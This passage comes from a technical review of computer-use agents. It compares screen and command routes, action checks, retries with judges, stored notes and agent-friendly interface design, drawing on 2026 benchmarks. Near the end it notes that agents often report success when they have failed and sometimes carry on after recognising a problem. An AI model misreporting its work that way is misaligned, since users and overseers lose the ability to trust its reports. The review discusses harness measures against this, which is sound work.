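where $C$ depends on the range of the loss, the number of possible models and the required level of confidence. More examples from the same version reduce only the middle term. The last term shrinks only with more versions, falling to 45% of its original size when $k$ rises from 1 to 5. In practice $C$ is so large that the formula cannot predict a success rate, but it does show why ten thousand recordings of one calendar might teach an agent little about the next.

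The formula also helps to explain why variety sometimes failed, because it assumes that the new version comes from the same population as the training versions. The agent that practised on 704 live websites saw plenty of variety, but WebArena's tasks were of a different kind. Ishmam and Marino had a similar result when they trained a model on WebArena-Lite, a smaller form of that benchmark, before training it on TimeWarp. The model did worse on TimeWarp than one trained on TimeWarp alone.

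A low loss does not guarantee success, because the loss measures only how well a model imitates its examples. Training on six versions did not help Qwen-3 4B until the examples included the teacher's planning and memory as well as its actions.

GUI-Perturbed is harder to reconcile with the argument, because its training pages were changed in the same ways as its test pages and the model still did not improve. The small LoRA correction in that experiment may have been too weak, since Ishmam and Marino found that LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 did much worse than full training. But their agent read text, so full training might not have helped a model that has to find buttons in an image.

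No published experiment here compares training on the same number of recordings from one version and from several. Ishmam and Marino came close when they varied the amount of training data. With more data, the model trained on one version levelled off, while the model trained on all six kept improving. But the single-version model learned only actions and the six-version model learned full responses, so either difference could be the reason. A direct test would train one model on 120 recordings from a single version and another on 20 recordings from each of six, all with full responses, then test both on a seventh version.

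## Measures taken while the agent runs

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change the system around it. They can give the agent more information than a screenshot provides, let it use commands, check each action or store notes for the next visit. These measures work even with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

### Are screenshots the cause?

The two most directly relevant studies have conflicting results. With TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino found that one Qwen model's performance varied more than twice as much across redesigns when it used marked screenshots as when it used text. In *RealGUINoise*, visual disturbances reduced performance less for agents that clicked on coordinates than for several agents that chose elements from the page's structure.

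TimeWarp is better designed for this purpose because it compares inputs within one model, but the pattern did not hold for plain screenshots. The agents in RealGUINoise differed in much more than their input. Their results also do not split neatly between agents that used pixels and agents that used structure, since OpenManus, which received no screenshots, lost the least performance.

Neither study can show whether a strong agent that fails on a changed page would succeed if given the page as text. Testing this would require running one current model in one framework on the same tasks with a screenshot, with text, and with both. The experiment would also have to separate changes that affect only the image, such as a new theme, from changes that affect only the code.

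Screenshots can contribute to failure when a model misreads the image or when the image lacks the necessary information. *Desktop-Delta Bench* points out that a saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. Missing information is the stronger reason to give an agent a source of information besides screenshots, because better vision helps with misreading but does little about what the image lacks.

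### Combining the screen with other routes

*Tactile* (2026) describes a harness that collects accessibility elements, recognised text and coordinates, and labels each candidate target with its source. The model chooses a candidate, and the harness operates it using the control's built-in action, such as "press", where possible. Otherwise, the harness uses the keyboard or coordinates from the latest screenshot. It can also reject a target that is out of date. An agent with this harness could press a "Save" button that has moved, or click a button that is missing from the accessibility tree.

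An agent can send a command instead of clicking buttons, for example to add an event with a given title, date and time. Zhu and Cai consider commands easier to check than clicks, because the service can confirm who sent a command, record it, reject it if it is badly formed, and return a structured result.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with command agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Each task had the same request, starting state and verifier for both. Screen agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Command agents could use only a set of commands for each application and were not allowed to edit the output files directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the average time per task.

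| Model | Screen | Commands | Time with screen | Time with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2 | – | 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | – | 69.3 | – | 163 s |

The paper mainly compares the best screen agent (59.1%) with the best command agent (48.2%), but the two used different models. The three models that attempted the tasks both ways succeeded only about half as often, or less, when using commands. The command agents also ran in different software, Codex and Claude Code, so using commands instead of the screen may not explain the whole gap.

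The command agents' original set of commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' checkpoints. In a sample of 80 failures by GPT-5.5, Zhou and colleagues attributed 94% to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. Other failures arose because an agent using commands has to supply names and identifiers that an application's window would fill in by default, and it may guess wrongly.

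The team then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they could satisfy every checkpoint, which raised its success rate to 69.3%. This is an upper estimate, because the repairs used the verifiers' code. Almost a third of the tasks still failed, and success fell slightly on documents and spreadsheets. Even with a complete set of commands, the agent has to choose the right ones.

Command agents and screen agents suit different tasks. When asked to create a four-page diagram with named shapes and connectors, every command agent finished, while screen agents ran out of steps partway through. When asked to add four chapter labels to an audio file, every screen agent succeeded and no command agent did. *OpenComputer* also reports that, on 343 tasks that suited both, screen agents passed more often and a command agent worked faster. But Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from that collection,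 so the two results are not independent.

*OpenComputer* had to exclude some applications because nobody can usefully operate them from a terminal. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), by contrast, used 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands, such as filtering many items by several conditions. Every agent that used commands beat every agent that used the screen, and took about half as many steps. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed only 68.9% of the tasks.

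These comparisons force an agent to use one route. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could choose their route on 244 OSWorld tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7 | 24.6 |
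| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to use both | 23.4 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.5 solved only three more tasks with commands available, which could easily be chance. But on tasks it solved both with and without commands, it took 1.55 times as many steps on average when it used only the screen. The large gain was in a small model that Shi and colleagues had trained on 4,923 successful attempts with both the screen and commands. Training barely raised its screen-only score, so it had mainly learned when and how to use commands. The training covered the same eight applications as the test, though not the same tasks.

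Two of these figures are doubtful. The paper's results for each application add up to 38.1% for the trained model, not 40.2%, and to 33.6% for EvoCUA-8B with commands. The latter total would change EvoCUA-8B's small gain to a loss of 7 points. The agents with commands also received the location of the input file, but the others did not.

None of these experiments changed an interface or tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A command should still work after a theme changes or a menu moves, because it uses neither, but an update can change commands too. Combining commands with the graphical interface can also leave the screen outdated. If a command edits a file that is open in a window, the window may still show the old version, so Shi and colleagues had to add software that refreshes it.

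### Checking each action

An agent can also predict the result of each action before taking it. Before pressing "Save", for instance, it might predict that the form will close and the appointment will appear on Thursday. The harness performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and a model checks whether the change from the previous screen matches the prediction. In *Coati* (2026), which presents an agent for Android phones, a small, fast model makes this check, and its result is added to the history for the next step.

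Two outcomes are not enough, because a slow page looks like a failure at first. *EchoPath* (2026) uses four for desktop actions:

- **Succeeded:** the expected result is visible, or other evidence proves it.
- **Progressed:** the screen has moved towards the goal, for example because a download dialog has opened.
- **Pending:** the program still seems to be working, and nothing is clearly in the way.
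- **Blocked:** nothing has changed, the wrong window is in front, or an error has appeared.

The right response depends on the action as well as the outcome. Waiting and taking another screenshot is almost always safe. Repeating a scroll is safe, but pressing "Save" again may create a second appointment if the first press worked. Undoing can fix a mistyped title but can't unsend an email. *Coati* counts consecutive failures of the same action, and a harness can use such a count to stop an agent that keeps repeating a useless click.

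False alarms matter more as agents improve. Suppose an action fails with probability $e$, the check detects a share $d$ of the failures, and it wrongly reports a share $f$ of the successes as failures. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-e)}{f(1-e)+de}.$$

If 2% of an agent's actions fail, and a check detects 90% of those failures but also flags 5% of successful actions as failures, then 73% of the check's alarms are false. An agent that retried after every alarm would mostly repeat actions that had worked.

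A correct click may also change nothing visible. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of choosing a colour before drawing a line. Its agent receives a written description of the differences between the screens before and after the click, and an instruction to accept such a click and continue. *Coati* adds a simple pixel comparison, which reports "no change" only if the whole screen is unchanged. Even a tiny change on or next to the target, such as a switch moving, counts as evidence that the action worked.

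Checks add time and computation. A model call after every action could double the number of calls, so *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* compares the screen at each milestone with the screen at the previous one. This uses fewer calls but detects mistakes later, when there is more to undo. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* makes no extra model calls. Each action names its target window and returns whether the input reached it. The agent can then read a saved file from disk to check its contents, fonts or number formats, which is much stronger evidence than a "Saved" message.

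### How well models read a change

A check that relies on screenshots depends on how accurately the model reads them. *Desktop-Delta Bench* measures this ability with recordings of people doing office work on Linux. Researchers at NVIDIA tested eight models in July 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

In one test, a model receives the screens from just before and just after an action and has to identify the action. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a model misses an action of a given kind or reports one that did not occur.

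| Model | Click | Drag | Scroll | Typing | Key command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The models recognised clicks and typing well but key commands poorly. Even the best model named the exact keys only 46.4% of the time. A running agent has an easier task because it has a record of its own action and only needs to judge the effect. But the benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because reviewers removed the 43% of recorded pairs in which the two screens did not clearly point to a single action.

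In the other test, a model has to put three screenshots from one recording in order. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 65.1%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among the six possible orders. The screenshots are seconds or minutes apart, with many actions between them, so 65.1% is not a per-step accuracy and can't be multiplied over the steps of a task.

Some sets of three screenshots include one from another recording, much as an agent's history might include a stale window. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the stray screenshot 97.1% of the time, but it both identified the stray and ordered the other two correctly only 51.4% of the time. So when it found the stray, it ordered the other two correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. An agent with this weakness could recognize that a window does not belong to its task but fail to tell whether the document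 on screen is the old or new version.

### Several attempts at one task

An agent's results vary from run to run, so a developer can have it try a task several times and keep the attempt that a judge rates best. The success rate of this method is at most pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For Agent S3 with GPT-5, pass@10 on OSWorld was about 78%.

Real judges make mistakes, and like the verifiers that filter training data, they are least reliable when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and the agent repeats the task until the judge accepts an attempt. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the judge accepts 62% of attempts, so the agent needs 1.6 attempts on average and the accepted one is right 87% of the time. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, as it might after a major redesign, it needs 3.7 attempts on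 average and the accepted one is right 33% of the time. If the agent cannot do the task at all, repeating it only makes the judge more likely to accept a failure.

A judge that operates the software itself, like the one *VeriCUA* uses in training, could also choose between finished attempts, but this would require running another agent after each one. If that agent finds nothing relevant, the judge has to rely on the original agent's screenshots.

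Retries made agents more reliable in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, but the gain would probably be smaller for an ordinary user, who doesn't have the benchmark's verifier. Retries can also be expensive. Three full attempts at a task would cost about $216 at the price of Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, not counting the cost of judging them.

All attempts need the same starting state, which is easy to arrange in a virtual machine but often impossible in a real account. Three attempts at booking the dentist appointment could leave three appointments in the calendar, and choosing the best one does not delete the other two or recall their invitations. A developer can run the attempts on a copy and repeat the best one in the real calendar, but the real calendar may have changed in the meantime. It is safer to have the model propose several next actions and a judge choose one before the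 harness carries out any of them. This avoids side effects from the rejected actions, but the judge has to choose without seeing the results.

### Notes from earlier visits

An agent that has navigated an application once can store what it learned as a fact ("the search box needs the exact title"), a plan or a list of recorded actions. *EchoPath* stores recorded actions from earlier runs for an agent to replay, and checks each step during the replay.

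An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows roughly how much a perfect note helps. They gave GPT-5.4 written directions for 176 tasks, with menu paths, confirmations and exact names, such as "Tracks > Add New > Mono Track" in an audio editor. The average time fell by a fifth, from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. The directions reduced exploration but did not make the agent much better at clicking accurately or keeping track of a long task. Notes might help more in unfamiliar software, which the experiment did not test separately.

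Plans drawn from an agent's own earlier runs have had mixed results, helping GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests.

A redesign can make an agent's saved notes harmful. If "Clear form" is now where "Save" used to be, an agent that clicks the recorded position will clear the form, which is worse than having no note. Plans that leave out the layout stay useful for longer, as those in TimeWarp did.

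The position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating stored knowledge as a hypothesis and testing it with a quick, harmless action before relying on it. For example, a calendar agent could open the menu and confirm that "New event" is still there before it starts creating a batch of twenty appointments. If the button is gone, the agent should discard that part of its stored knowledge and explore the interface.

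### Changing the interface instead of the agent

The owner of an application can also make it easier for agents to use. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) presents Affora, a set of web components and design rules with programs that check some of them. The main rule is that every control, choice and result should always be present in the page's structure, while colours, typefaces and layout may vary.

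Gao's first experiment used sixty kinds of component, such as menus and date pickers, each built in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries. A mid-sized model completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and between 68% and 87% of the same tasks in the libraries. Typical obstacles were choices that appear only after a click, controls whose state does not appear in the page's code, and confirmation messages that vanish. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the names and roles of controls raised success from 43% to 67%, and making the choices and states permanently available raised it to 90%.

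A second experiment kept this structure fixed and changed the appearance of five components, using sixteen themes and six layouts. Agents working from the page's structure completed 99.5% of the tasks across the themes, the same as with the browser's standard look. Agents working from images completed 92% across the themes and 94% with the standard look. Exaggerating or contradicting familiar visual cues made almost no difference, but the images in that test had marks on the controls. The results therefore support free choice of themes for agents that receive the structure or marks, but do not show how an agent working from raw pixels would perform.

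Gao also tested familiar design advice. Error messages that explained how to fix the problem helped agents recover. Extra confirmations and forms split over several pages added steps but were not shown to improve task completion.

On interfaces with known faults, Affora raised completion from 46 of 60 attempts to all 60. A separate instruction file for agents did equally well, while standard accessibility labels and structured data did not help (45 of 60). The file is probably less work for the owner, but it can go out of date when the page changes.

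The gains on applications that Gao had not built were uneven. An "unclear label" is one that does not indicate what lies behind it.

| Interface | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, published rules | 9 of 117 (8%) | 9 of 117 (8%) |
| WebShop, rules extended to cover its fault | 9 of 117 (8%) | 80 of 117 (68%) |
| shadcn-admin, unclear labels | 16 of 71 (23%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |
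| shadcn-admin, clear labels | 70 of 89 (79%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |
| Ant Design Pro, unclear labels | 12 of 18 (67%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| MUI dashboard | 95 of 120 (79%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Atomic CRM | 71 of 98 (72%) | 70 of 99 (71%) |

The rules helped where an interface had a fault they covered and did almost nothing elsewhere. The large gain on WebShop came only after Gao had found the site's fault, a kind of hidden option button, and written a rule for it. The agents were small and mid-sized versions of GPT-5.6 with little reasoning, and a stronger model might find hidden choices without help. Gao did not test whether people find the revised interfaces as easy to use. Affora also needs the application's owner to cooperate, so it cannot help with the many applications whose owners do nothing.

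### When to ask the user

Some problems have no technical remedy. If two dentists appear in the address book, or the only free hour clashes with a meeting, another screenshot will not show what the user wants. A simple rule compares the cost of a question, $c$, with the expected cost of a mistake. If the agent is right with probability $p$ and a mistake costs $L$, it should ask when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

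Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and a wrong appointment takes 20 minutes to correct. The agent should then ask when its chance of error exceeds 5%. If cancelling the wrong appointment means losing a place that took months to get, and the user would give 1,000 minutes to avoid that, the threshold is 0.1%. The agent should therefore ask before almost any irreversible step but rarely before a reversible one. Gao's result on confirmations should be read with this calculation in mind, because the experiment measured their drawbacks but not the mistakes they might prevent.

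Estimating $p$ is difficult because agents often report success when they have failed. Zhu and Cai argue that verification should not rely on the agent's own belief. A harness can instead use outside signs, such as several failed attempts in a row, a control that is described in a note but missing from the interface, or a saved file that does not match the request. Wang and colleagues recommend a slower second level of control that revises the plan when corrections keep failing and turns to a person if necessary. The harness may also have to enforce the pause, since Shayegani and colleagues found that agents sometimes recognised a problem and carried on.

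Zhu and Cai distinguish agents that only recommend actions, agents that take reversible actions with approval, and agents that make changes directly. After a redesign, a developer could move an agent to a more restricted level, so that it fills in the new form but leaves "Save" to the user until it has worked reliably for a while. The user then needs to know what the agent has already done, what remains and what cannot be undone. Gao suggests showing this in the application itself instead of in a log of clicks, but has not tested the idea with people.
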